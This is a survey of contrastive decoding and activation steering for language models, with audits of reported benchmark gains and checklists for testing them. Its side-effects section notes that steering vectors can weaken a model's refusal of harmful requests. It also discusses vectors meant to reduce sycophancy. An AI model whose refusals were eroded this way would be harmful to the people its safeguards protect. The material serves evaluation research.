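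Even a well-chosen pair of models differs in unintended ways. On TruthfulQA, LLaMA-33B answered "I have no comment" to 38.1% of the questions, and subtracting LLaMA-7B raised this to 62.7%. The prompt includes that reply, and Chuang and colleagues suspect that the 33B model is better at following the prompt than the 7B model, so the subtraction amplified this difference too. A steering vector built from German texts that also happen to be longer has the same problem.

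### A late layer and an early one

DoLa (Chuang et al.) gets both sets of logits from one model. Applying the matrix that produces the final logits to the residual stream after any earlier layer gives a rough next-token distribution for that layer.

In LLaMA-7B, these distributions settle early for function words and words copied from the question, but keep changing up to the last few layers for names and dates. Chuang and colleagues take the late changes as a sign that the model is adding factual knowledge. Asked for the capital of Washington State, a model may give "Seattle" a similar probability at every layer, while "Olympia" gains only towards the end. If the final layer gives Olympia 0.5 and Seattle 0.4, and an early layer gives them 0.1 and 0.4, dividing the final probabilities by the early ones makes DoLa favour Olympia by five to one.

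The best early layer varies from token to token, so DoLa picks one at each step. It compares the final distribution p with the distribution q from each candidate layer, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m), where m = ½(p + q)

The divergence is zero when p and q are identical and grows as they differ more. DoLa chooses the layer with the largest divergence, on the reasoning that the model's prediction must have changed most since that layer. It then scores each token by the pure ratio of its probability at the final layer to its probability at the chosen layer, subject to the plausibility constraint with a = 0.1. In the experiments, Chuang and colleagues also penalized repeated tokens, because the contrast sometimes made the model repeat earlier sentences.

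Chuang and colleagues divided each model's layers into two to four blocks and used validation questions to choose which block would supply the candidate layers. The top block worked best on TruthfulQA and the bottom block on GSM8K. Within the block, the divergence rule seems to matter, since picking the early layer at random gave worse results than using no contrast. A single fixed layer was also unreliable, because layer 10 was best on one sample of GSM8K questions and layer 2 on another.

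With LLaMA-7B, DoLa raised the combined score for truth and informativeness on TruthfulQA from 26.9% to 40.8%. ITI reached 43.5%, but it requires labelled answers. On GSM8K, DoLa raised the 65B model's score from 51.2% to 54.0% but lowered the 7B model's by less than a point. Almost all of this evidence comes from the first generation of LLaMA models, and results on later ones are less encouraging.

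### The same model with and without part of its input

Another way to use a single model is to run it on two different inputs. Classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation, contrasts a run that has the prompt with one that doesn't. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, write it as

new z = z(without prompt) + γ (z(with prompt) − z(without prompt))

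Rearranging this gives the shared formula with λ = γ − 1. A guidance strength of γ = 1 therefore means ordinary decoding, while a weight of λ = 1 in the other papers means a strong contrast. Anyone copying settings between papers has to convert them.

At γ = 1.5, LLaMA-7B's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from 73.6% to 81.3%. Its accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model has to answer from memory, fell from 56.0% to 52.7%. Accuracy also fell for all four LLaMA models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, even though BoolQ gives the model a short text to read, as LAMBADA does.

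Sanchez and colleagues also replace the empty prompt in the subtracted run with a "negative prompt", which is any prompt that the output should move away from. This suits chat assistants, whose system instructions often have little effect. For example, a small assistant told to answer enthusiastically gave a flat summary of the Cambridge Analytica scandal without guidance, but with guidance at γ = 5 its answer began "Oh my goodness! What a scandal!"

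Context-aware decoding runs the model with and without a source document, keeping the question in both runs. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that has read a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022. Asked how many times Argentina has won, the model still answers "Two", because its training data ended before the last win. "Two" is probable with or without the document, so the ratio between its two probabilities is modest, while "Three" becomes much more probable with the document. If the document has no bearing on the next token, both runs give the same probabilities and the method changes nothing.

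Shi and colleagues used λ = 0.5 for summaries and λ = 1 for questions on which the document and the model's memory conflict. One of their tests, NQ-Swap, replaces the correct answer in a document with a random name and counts a reply as right if it repeats that name. LLaMA-30B's score rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. The test measures how often a model follows the document, whether or not the document is true, so the same method would also amplify an error in a retrieved page. The gain was much smaller for a model that already relied on its documents. The 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5, which had been trained to follow instructions, rose from 73.0% to 77.1% on NQ-Swap and lost three points on the unaltered questions. Wang and colleagues list later variants for imperfect documents, including one that subtracts the model's predictions with an irrelevant passage instead of its predictions with no passage.

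### Carrying the effect of training to another model

Contrasts can also isolate what a model learned in training. The favoured and subtracted logits then come from two versions of a small model, and their difference adjusts a third, usually larger, model:

new z = z(base) + λ (z(expert) − z(anti-expert))

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) use this formula in *DExperts*. It reduces to the shared formula if the base model also serves as the expert. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on toxic online comments and another on harmless ones, then used the pair to adjust GPT-2 Large. When they sampled 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts, the chance that at least one of a prompt's continuations was toxic fell from 52.0% to 12.8%. With a much smaller expert and anti-expert, it fell to 11.8%, but the text was somewhat less fluent.

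Using an expert model to favour some tokens can steer tone more effectively than only using an anti-expert to penalise others. Liu, Sap and colleagues tried to get positive continuations from prompts that GPT-2 always continued in a negative tone. They succeeded 36.4% of the time with an expert trained on positive film reviews and an anti-expert trained on negative ones, but only 4.4% of the time with the anti-expert alone. The anti-expert only steers the output away from negative text, and most text that isn't negative is neutral rather than positive.

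Proxy-tuning uses the same formula with λ = 1 to imitate the tuning that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) started with the logits of the raw Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, added those of the 7B chat model and subtracted those of the raw 7B model. The models need not belong to the same family, but they must share a vocabulary, because the formula adds logits token by token. The method closed 88% of the gap between the raw 70B model and Meta's 70B chat model, averaged over five measures.

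The results behind the average vary widely by task. Proxy-tuning almost matched the real chat model at following open-ended instructions (88.0% against 90.4%) and beat it on TruthfulQA's open questions. On GSM8K it raised accuracy from 9.6% to 32.0%, but the real chat model reached 51.8%, so only about half of the gap closed. Liu, Han and colleagues found that the tokens that gained most on TruthfulQA were mostly stylistic, such as those in "While some people may" or "is a common myth". In a test with a small model specialised in Python, the combination had little or no advantage over the small model alone. The 70B model with the adjustment solved 70.7% of one set of programming problems, against 68.9% for the small model. On a second set the small model did better, at 53.6% against 50.6%.

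*RAST* extends the idea to reasoning learned through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training rewards correct answers. To see how much this training changes, Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) first gave a base model text written by its trained counterpart and checked at each position whether the base model would have chosen the same token. It did so more than 95% of the time. The exceptions were mostly tokens that start a check, a change of approach or a return to an earlier step. If training mainly affects a few such decisions, a small model's logits may show where they occur, even for a larger model.

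The results on MATH-500 seem to support this. Qwen2.5-32B scored 68.6% on its own and 80.7% with the adjustment from a trained 14B model, while direct reinforcement learning on the 32B model gave 81.3%. However, the trained 14B model scored 78.2% alone, so running it alongside two other models adds only 2.5 points. The advantage over the 14B model was larger on AMC, a set of competition problems (65.2% against 58.7%), and under one point on GSM8K. The unadjusted 32B model's score is also not directly comparable with the others, because it came from greedy decoding and they came from sampling. Adjustments from smaller trained models helped less, giving 79.0% on MATH-500 with a 7B model and 73.7% with a 1.5B model, though the 1.5B model's prompt did not match its training.

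The three-part formula also works in the opposite direction, to shorten a model's reasoning. *DoubtLess* (2026) prompts a second model once to be brief and once to be verbose, and uses the difference between the two sets of logits to adjust the large model's logits while it reasons. This makes the large model less likely to choose tokens that start another round of checking, the kind that RAST makes more likely. The method restores the large model's own logit for the token that ends the reasoning, so that the contrast doesn't force the reasoning to end early. It also chooses only from tokens in the large model's own top-p set.

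There is a link between these methods and edits to the weights. If training changes a model's weights θ by a small amount Δ, then

log p(w; θ + Δ) − log p(w; θ) ≈ Δ · ∇ log p(w; θ)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The left-hand side is the pure-ratio score, so the score of each token is roughly the amount by which the weight change favours it. Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, use this to explain why a contrast can transfer skills through text. They contrasted chat models with their own raw versions, under the plausibility constraint, and had them answer about 250,000 instructions. They then trained other models on the answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of instruction-following, these students had higher win rates than students of ordinary answers in all nine pairings of teacher and student.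 An AI judge rated the two sets of answers about equally good, which suggests that the contrast changed what a student could learn from the text more than it changed the text's quality.

### Guidance by a trained scorer

An older approach starts from the same application of Bayes' rule as PPLM but changes the probabilities directly:

new p(w) ∝ p(w) × p(a | text so far, then w)^λ

Here p(a | …) is the probability that the text will have the attribute a if w comes next. FUDGE estimates it with a classifier trained on unfinished texts to predict whether the finished text will have the attribute. GeDi estimates it with a small language model trained to write text that fits either of two labels, such as toxic and non-toxic. GeDi compares each token's probability under the two labels and applies Bayes' rule. Reward-guided decoding replaces the classifier with a reward model, which gives text a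 numerical score.

Liu, Sap and colleagues argue that using the small models' probabilities directly works better than first converting them into a classification. In their toxicity test, the chance of at least one toxic continuation was 21.7% with GeDi and 12.8% with DExperts, and GeDi's text was less fluent. However, they used GeDi's released model with its recommended settings, while they trained the DExperts models for the test and chose λ after looking at the trade-off with fluency.

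### Cost in forward passes

| Method | Runs for each token | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| DoLa | 1 | 1–8% more time |
| Contrastive decoding | 1 large, 1 small | About 3% more computation for a 65B model with a 1.5B one |
| Classifier-free guidance, context-aware decoding | 2 of the same model | Almost double the computation |
| DExperts, proxy-tuning, RAST | 1 large, 2 small | About 20% more for a 70B model with two 7B ones, about 90% more for a 32B model with two 14B ones |
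| *DoubtLess* | 1 large, 2 of a second model while reasoning | Depends on the size of the second model |
| GeDi | 1 large, 2 small | Depends on the size of the small model |
| FUDGE, reward-guided decoding | 1 large, plus the scorer on each candidate token | Grows with the number of candidates |

The percentages for the three-model methods are estimates from parameter counts, since the computation for each token is roughly proportional to a model's size. Liu, Han and colleagues used two 7B models to adjust both a 70B model and a 13B one. The two small models add little to the computation of the 70B model but more than double that of the 13B model.

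Classifier-free guidance runs the model twice for each token, which takes about as much computation as running a model with twice as many parameters once. Sanchez and colleagues find that guidance also improves results about as much as doubling the number of parameters. The guided model needs less memory for its weights than the larger model, because both runs share them.

Ouyang and colleagues justify RAST by comparing it with training, and estimate that it needs up to 50% less GPU memory than reinforcement learning on the large model. But training happens once, whereas RAST has to keep all three models loaded and run them for every token, so its advantage over training shrinks as the system answers more queries.

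## Do these methods beat simpler alternatives, and what do they break?

Contrastive decoding can double the computation, so it is worth using only if it outperforms greedy decoding, which adds none. Similarly, a steering vector built from hundreds of paired examples needs to work better than a sentence in the prompt. When researchers ran these comparisons in 2025 and 2026, they found that some well-known gains had other causes.

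### Contrastive decoding against greedy decoding

Much of this evidence comes from vision-language models, which answer questions about images and sometimes mention objects that aren't there. Contrastive methods try to reduce these errors by running the model a second time on a damaged input and subtracting the result. Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD) adds noise to the image, Instruction Contrastive Decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction, and Self-Introspective Decoding (SID) keeps only image tokens with low attention scores. The damaged run is meant to depend more on which objects usually occur together, so subtracting it should remove hallucinated objects.

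The methods owe much of their reputation to POPE, a benchmark of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half of which have the answer "yes". In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) ran VCD and SID with greedy decoding and counted the "yes" answers. On one set of questions, the unedited LLaVA-v1.5-7B answered "yes" only 39.2% of the time and was 87.1% accurate. VCD raised the share of "yes" answers to 46.4% and accuracy to 88.6%. On another set, where the unedited model already answered "yes" 54.0% of the time, VCD raised the share to 63.3% and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. The damaged run answered "no" 72% of the time on the first set, so subtracting it favours "yes".

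If VCD only pushes answers towards "yes", a cruder push should work as well. Yin and colleagues tried two sham methods that cannot improve the model's use of the image. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the question. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. These are the accuracies on the first set of questions:

| | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | LLaVA-v1.5-13B | QwenVL-7B |
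|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.1% | 86.7% | 85.9% |
| VCD | 88.6% | 89.2% | 87.7% |
| SID | 87.9% | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| Sham: added sentence | 87.6% | 90.2% | 87.3% |
| Sham: close calls become "yes" | 89.6% | 90.0% | 88.2% |

The second sham beat VCD in all nine combinations of three models and three question sets.

Many papers on these methods instead report gains over ordinary sampling. In that comparison, the plausibility constraint, which discards tokens much less probable than the top one, has a large effect. In an example from Yin and colleagues, a model assigns 91.2% to "no", the correct answer, and 8.8% to "yes", so sampling gets it wrong about one time in eleven. At the usual setting of 0.1, the constraint discards every token below 9.12%, a tenth of the top probability. Only "no" remains, and sampling becomes greedy decoding.

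Yin and colleagues then applied the constraint without any contrast. Across nine combinations of model and question set, accuracy rose by 1.2 to 1.6 points, compared with 1.3 to 2.8 points for VCD, which includes the constraint. On average, the constraint alone gave about 70% of VCD's gain and a larger gain than ICD or SID. They conclude that the gains have nothing to do with reducing hallucinations. That is slightly stronger than these results support, because VCD's average lead of 0.6 points over the constraint alone could come from either the shift towards "yes" or a real improvement.

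In July 2026, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, extended the test to written captions and two newer models. Each model described 500 images, and they measured the share of captions that mentioned at least one absent object:

| | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
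| Sampling with VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding did best on all three models, with half the computation of VCD. Bendre and colleagues also kept the constraint but replaced VCD's adjustments to the logits with random noise of the same average and spread. On LLaVA, captions mentioned an object absent from the image 51.4% of the time with the noise and 57.2% with VCD. VCD's adjustments therefore did worse than ones that carried no information, though the noise was weak enough that its result is close to that of the constraint alone.

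On POPE, they replaced the contrast with a single constant that favoured "yes" equally on all 9,000 questions. The best constant gave 86.9% accuracy, against 85.5% for greedy decoding, and beat all three contrastive methods even though it contains no information about the images. They found it by trying values on the same questions, which slightly inflates its accuracy.

Bendre and colleagues also examined LLaVA's "yes" answers individually, of which 257 were hallucinations and 3,453 were correct. A useful contrast would push the hallucinated answers towards "no" and leave the correct ones alone. VCD pushed 96.5% of the hallucinated answers further towards "yes", by an average of 3.3 in log-odds, compared with 3.6 for the correct ones. A linear classifier could detect from the model's activations whether the object was present, so the activations contained the information needed for a better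 correction. But much of that information also survived in the damaged runs, and the subtraction cancels whatever both runs share.

### A test of the contrast itself

Yes-or-no questions are a poor way to test a method that shifts answers towards "yes". Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, a benchmark from November 2026, avoid the problem by making objects compete with each other. They took 2,000 images and wrote a multiple-choice question for each, with five objects as options. In the main version one object is present and four are absent, some of them chosen because they often appear in similar scenes. Chen and colleagues read the logits at the first answer token, before any constraint, and compute a margin for each pair of a present object g and an absent object h:

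margin = [z⁺(g) − z⁻(g)] − [z⁺(h) − z⁻(h)]

A positive margin means that the contrast favours the object that is really there. For each question they average the margin over the absent objects. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B are as follows, with the contrast weight λ as before:

| Method | Questions with a positive margin | Accuracy, λ = 1 | Accuracy, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
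| VCD | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

VCD again fails. The other methods do better than the earlier studies would suggest, including AvisC, which builds its subtracted run by altering the image tokens inside the model. The margins also help explain the results at λ = 3. SID corrected 288 answers at λ = 1 but broke 81 that had been right, and a larger λ amplifies both kinds of change. ICD broke only 8 and AvisC 15, so they had more to gain from a larger λ. SID and AvisC also improved accuracy on the three other models tested, while ICD lowered it on both versions of InstructBLIP.

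A positive margin can also come from sharpening the distribution. If the subtracted run is just a less confident copy of the favoured one, the contrast has this effect, and the margin is positive wherever the model already ranks the present object above the average absent one. Sharpening also improves accuracy under sampling, which is what Chen and colleagues measure. On POPE, AvisC raised the share of present objects that the model confirmed from 74.4% to 76.0% and lowered the share of absent objects it wrongly confirmed from 8.1% to 7.0%. A shift towards "yes" can't produce both changes, but sharper sampling can. Greedy decoding is therefore the comparison to look for here too.

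### How much of this applies to text?

Text-only methods use the same formula and often the same constraint, so part of the criticism applies to them too. If a paper compares constrained contrastive decoding with unrestricted sampling, some of the gain may come from the constraint rather than the contrast. Answering habits also shift in text. LLaMA-33B replied "I have no comment" more often under contrastive decoding, and these replies count as true on TruthfulQA, just as extra "yes" answers can be mistaken for better vision.

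The explanation for VCD's failure applies less well to context-aware decoding. VCD subtracts a run on a noisy image, which still shows roughly what was in the original. Context-aware decoding removes the source document from the subtracted run, so the subtraction doesn't cancel the document's content. No fixed shift could produce its large gain on NQ-Swap, because the name that the model must repeat differs from question to question. The vision results are a reason to test text-only methods against better baselines, but they don't show that those methods fail.

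### Steering against prompting

The usual benchmark for steering is AxBench, which Wu, Arora and colleagues released in 2025. It tests how well a method can make a model bring a given concept, one of 500, into its answers to unrelated instructions. A judge model rates how clearly each answer expresses the concept, how relevant it is to the instruction and how fluent it is. Prompting beat the activation methods in the original comparison. Some later methods have scored higher than prompting, but AxBench doesn't measure most of what an intervention could damage.

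*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) introduces SteerScope, a suite of 15 metrics. One measures how clearly the answers express the target concept, and eleven measure side effects, including those on knowledge, mathematics, social bias and refusals. The other three cover transfer to other languages and dependence on training data. The paper tests 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B: 19 that edit activations, two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning.

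No activation method on either model expressed the concept more strongly than the better prompt without also causing larger side effects on average. The strongest competitor was A-PSR, which learns how far to push each token at every layer to imitate the effect of prompts. On the 9B model, it raised the concept score by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2 and worsened the eleven side-effect metrics by an average of 12% of their range.

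The table shows results for the 2B model on 50 concepts, with each method at the strength that gave the best combined AxBench score. All three ratings run from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
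| HyperSteer, in which a second network generates the vector | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The standard steering vector, a simple difference of averages, had a third of the prompt's effect and did more damage. Yang and colleagues applied all single-layer methods at layer 20 in both models because some of the learned methods were trained at that layer. The simple vector might have done better at another layer.

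The comparison depends on how one weights the eleven side effects. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights, and in more than 99.8% of them no other method beat the prompt on both concept score and side effects. When they favoured weights concentrated on a few side effects, the figure fell to 89% for the 2B model and 92% for the 9B model. So someone who cares about only one or two side effects may find a vector that beats the prompt on both. The judge model also adds uncertainty. In AxBench's check, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.58, which is only moderate agreement, though about the same as between people (0.57).

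The main defense of steering, which Yang and colleagues accept, is that users can adjust a vector's strength but not a prompt's. A vector therefore offers a range of combinations of effect and damage where a prompt gives only one, and that range includes concept scores the prompt did not reach. A-PSR also had a larger effect than prompting, so the result doesn't show that prompting is better outright. Users have to decide whether a stronger effect is worth the extra damage.

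Steering also does relatively well when the target is broad. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested targets at three levels of detail, from broad (sounding enthusiastic) to narrower (using celebratory emphasis) to exact wording (including the word "hooray"). Outputs received a single score from 0 to 4 that combined concept, relevance and fluency. For Gemma-2-9B, averaged over three subject areas, a difference-of-averages vector scored 3.00 on the broad targets and a simple prompt scored 2.96. On exact wording, the vector scored 0.09 and the prompt 3.12. RePS, a method that trains its vector, dropped less, from 3.02 to 1.92. Prompting also scored higher overall on Qwen and Llama models.

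### What did the vector change?

A steering vector may raise a score for an unintended reason. One way to check is to add random vectors for comparison. ITI's random directions had almost no effect on truthfulness, but Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found a larger effect from random vectors in *SteerCheck*, an August 2026 audit. The CAA vector they tested was meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, that is, less inclined to agree with whatever the user claims. Because two vectors of equal length can disturb a model to very different degrees, they scaled each random vector until it changed next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts as much as the CAA vector did.

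The real vector moved the model's preference between the two answers by 4.23 in the intended direction. The 320 random vectors moved it by 1.12 on average, or 26.5% as much, and none matched the real one. Reversing the real vector moved the preference by 3.90 in the opposite direction. The vector's direction clearly matters, but vectors with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the real one (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in direction) still produced 73% of its effect. A vector that beats random ones therefore has a useful direction, but it may not isolate the concept it is named after.

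Luo and colleagues also tried a stricter control, rebuilding the vector after randomly swapping which text in each pair counted as the positive example. Of 320 such vectors, four had a larger effect than the original, and the original failed the test they had fixed in advance. But all four closely resembled the original, with cosines above 0.8, and a quarter of the whole set had cosines above 0.5. Random swapping can leave much of the original direction intact, so this failure is hard to interpret.

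Luo and colleagues tested a vector meant to make models less sycophantic. For each of 64 facts, they wrote one prompt in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. They tested Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite and scored the answers in two ways. All four combinations of model and scoring method improved when the user was wrong, but three got worse when the user was right. In those three, the vector seems to have made the model contradict the user regardless of the facts, a problem that would have been missed if every user in the test had been wrong.

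The results differed again when the models wrote freely and three people rated the answers. DeepSeek stated the correct fact 17 percentage points more often when the user was wrong, with no loss when the user was right. Qwen, which had the only clean result earlier, improved by less than two points, which could be chance. Luo and colleagues had planned to use an automatic judge, but it agreed too poorly with the human raters to pass their accuracy threshold.

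A vector can also pick up the format of the examples. CAA vectors often come from multiple-choice questions, where the intended answer always has a letter attached. In another audit from August 2026, *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues built vectors from questions about social norms in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". They kept the vectors fixed and changed what the letters stood for. A vector built to favour "expected" over "taboo" should then favour whichever letter now stands for "expected" if it works on meaning, but should still favour C if it works on letters. The table shows averages over four models and three pairs of labels, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of equal length. A push of 4.63 multiplies the odds by about 100.

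| A, B and C stand for | Push towards the original letter | Push towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

In the second and third rows, where every letter changed its meaning, the vectors pushed slightly away from the intended meaning. When Gao and colleagues built the vectors from activations read before the answer options appeared, 98% of the push towards the letter disappeared.

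On Social Chemistry 101, another dataset about norms, the vectors instead followed the meaning under all five relabellings. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, they followed the letters in three models but the meaning in Qwen2.5-7B. A multiple-choice gain may therefore be genuine, but checking this requires more than one labelling.

Gao and colleagues also compared multiple-choice scores with free text for published CAA vectors on two Llama 2 chat models. The refusal vector greatly raised the multiple-choice score but did not increase refusals in free text. The sycophancy vector left the multiple-choice score unchanged or slightly lower but made free-text answers more sycophantic. Only the hallucination vector had the intended effect on both.

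### Side effects on capability and safety

In SteerScope, side effects generally grew with the intended effect as Yang and colleagues raised the steering strength. Relevance suffers easily, because a model that brings a concept into every answer may stop answering the question, but other metrics worsened too. On the 2B model, A-PSR worsened the eleven side-effect metrics by an average of 11% of their range. If the 50 concepts in the earlier table are typical, relevance fell by 24% of its range and fluency by 3%, so the other nine metrics, which include knowledge, reasoning, bias and refusals, must have worsened by about 10% on average. The mathematics test used only the easiest level of its benchmark, so harder reasoning could suffer more.

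Some small positive steering strengths raised the 2B model's score on the MMLU exam. These gains vanished or became losses when Yang and colleagues reversed the vectors, so they depended on the particular direction and not just on slightly disturbing the model. Side effects also depend on the prompt's language. With prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, most methods kept their effect on the concept, but relevance fell further than in English for 11 of the 13 methods compared, and fluency fell further for 9.

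Contrastive decoding also has side effects. In Yin and colleagues' test with greedy decoding, VCD lowered LLaVA's perception score on MME, a broad test of vision-language skills, from 1,475 to 1,390. It also raised the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image from 21.6% to 25.4%. This may be partly because contrasts change the style of the text. Chen and colleagues found that five contrastive methods all made sampled captions more descriptive. In a separate test, they added descriptive words to the start of a caption without naming any new objects, and the share of the model's continuations with a hallucinated object rose from 20.0% to 31.7%. In text-only models, too strong a contrast can damage reasoning, as with LLaMA-65B's lower GSM8K score at λ = 1.

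Safety behaviour should be measured separately because it doesn't follow the other metrics. In SteerScope, the ranking of methods by how often they made the model refuse harmless requests had little or negative correlation with most other side-effect rankings. *SteeringSafety*, a 2026 benchmark by Siu, Crispino and colleagues, measures how steering one behaviour changes others across nine areas of safety. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found that even vectors for apparently harmless traits can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests if they point partly against its refusal direction, or strengthen it if they point partly along that direction.

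### What a claimed gain should survive

The evidence needed depends on the claim. As Gao and colleagues point out, a comparison with random vectors can show that a score moved, while a claim about what the model writes requires tests on written answers. For a claim that a method is worth using, the following six checks are a reasonable minimum:

1. Compare the method with greedy decoding on the same model. For steering, also compare it with a carefully written prompt.
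2. Remove the part that supposedly does the work and keep everything else. For a contrast, this means running the constraint alone, then replacing the difference in logits with a constant or with noise. For a vector, it means adding many random vectors, scaled to disturb unrelated prompts equally.
3. Include cases that call for the opposite answer, such as absent objects or users who are right, and count the answers that got worse as well as those that improved.
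4. Change the labels and order of the answer options, then test free text. If a model grades the text, check a sample of its grades against people's.
5. Choose the layer, strength and any other settings on separate data, and report results at several strengths.
6. At the strength that produced the gain, measure relevance, fluency, knowledge, multi-step reasoning and refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

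## Do results carry over to other model families?

Researchers can carry a method over to another model by repeating the procedure there, to build a new vector or choose new layers, or by reusing a finished vector from the first model. Claims that a method is general usually concern the procedure, and researchers have often made them after testing only a few models.

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three methods on a much wider range of models. They tested DoLa, which contrasts a model's final layer with an earlier one, on 10 models from 7 families, and function vectors and task vectors, which stand in for worked examples in the prompt, on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They count each generation of Llama as a separate family.

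A method can fail on a new model simply because its settings suited the old one, so Da Silva and colleagues searched for better settings. For DoLa, they compared four ranges of candidate layers, kept the best, and then tried six thresholds for the plausibility constraint. They chose both settings using the same questions on which they report scores, which gives DoLa an advantage over the plain model.

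### DoLa on ten models

The table gives TruthfulQA's single-answer score, which is the share of questions on which the model ranks the one true option above every false one. It also gives accuracy on FACTOR, the share of news passages for which the model ranks the correct continuation above the incorrect ones. Llama 1 7B is the model earlier sections called LLaMA-7B.

| Model | TruthfulQA, plain | TruthfulQA, DoLa | FACTOR, plain | FACTOR, DoLa |
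|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Mistral v0.1 7B | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
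| Qwen 2 72B | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

With DoLa, only Llama 1 7B improves on both TruthfulQA and FACTOR, and it belongs to the model family on which Chuang and colleagues developed the method. Pythia gains three points on TruthfulQA but loses three on FACTOR. On TruthfulQA, five models score the same as they do without DoLa, and three score worse.

The smaller changes are not reliable. The same paper has a second set of plain scores, which differs for some models. With those scores, Qwen 2 7B gains about two points instead of losing two, and Llama 3 70B loses more than one point. The gain for Llama 1 7B and the five-point loss for Qwen 2 72B appear with both sets.

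Even the gain for Llama 1 7B on TruthfulQA appears only when the threshold of the plausibility constraint is 0, which switches the constraint off. At the usual threshold of 0.1, the score is 0.255, slightly below the plain model's 0.257. A multiple-choice test doesn't need the constraint, because the software only scores answers that people have already written. The constraint can even do harm, since a single token below the threshold gives a whole answer a probability of zero. When a model writes its own text, however, the constraint keeps out tokens like "NetMessage", so a threshold of 0 would probably be unusable. The gain on FACTOR doesn't have this problem, because Llama 1 7B did best on that test with the threshold at 0.1.

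### A missing softmax

Chuang and colleagues had reported larger multiple-choice gains for Llama 1 7B, and Da Silva and colleagues traced part of the difference to how Chuang and colleagues added up the scores. The usual score for an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. A log-probability is never above zero, so an extra token can never raise the total. DoLa's contrast is the logarithm of the ratio of the final layer's probability to the earlier layer's. It becomes a log-probability only after a softmax, which Chuang and colleagues did not apply before summing.

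According to Da Silva and colleagues, the values they summed were all positive, so every extra token raised the total. If each token scores 2, for example, a 5-token answer gets 10 and a 12-token answer gets 24, regardless of which is true. On some TruthfulQA questions the true answer is also the longest, so the error produces correct predictions for them.

With the softmax restored, the single-answer score for Llama 1 7B stayed at 0.32, but the share of probability given to all the true options fell from 0.64 to 0.52. The plain model scores 0.41 on this second measure, so about half of the reported gain came from the missing softmax.

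Da Silva and colleagues then left out DoLa. They took the plain model's logits, shifted them so that none was negative, added 20 to each and summed them without a softmax. Every token adds at least 20, so the total depends mostly on the number of tokens. On Llama 1 7B this gave 0.32 on the single-answer score and 0.62 on the second metric, the same as DoLa without the softmax in their runs. On all ten models, adding the constant gave a higher single-answer score than DoLa without the softmax. Like the sham methods that Yin and colleagues used against VCD, the constant contains no information about the right answer.

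The error affects only multiple-choice scores. Chuang and colleagues also found a gain in graded free-text answers, and that gain doesn't depend on these sums. Da Silva and colleagues did not repeat the free-text test because OpenAI no longer offers the GPT-3 models that graded the answers. Their results don't show whether DoLa improves free-text answers in newer families.

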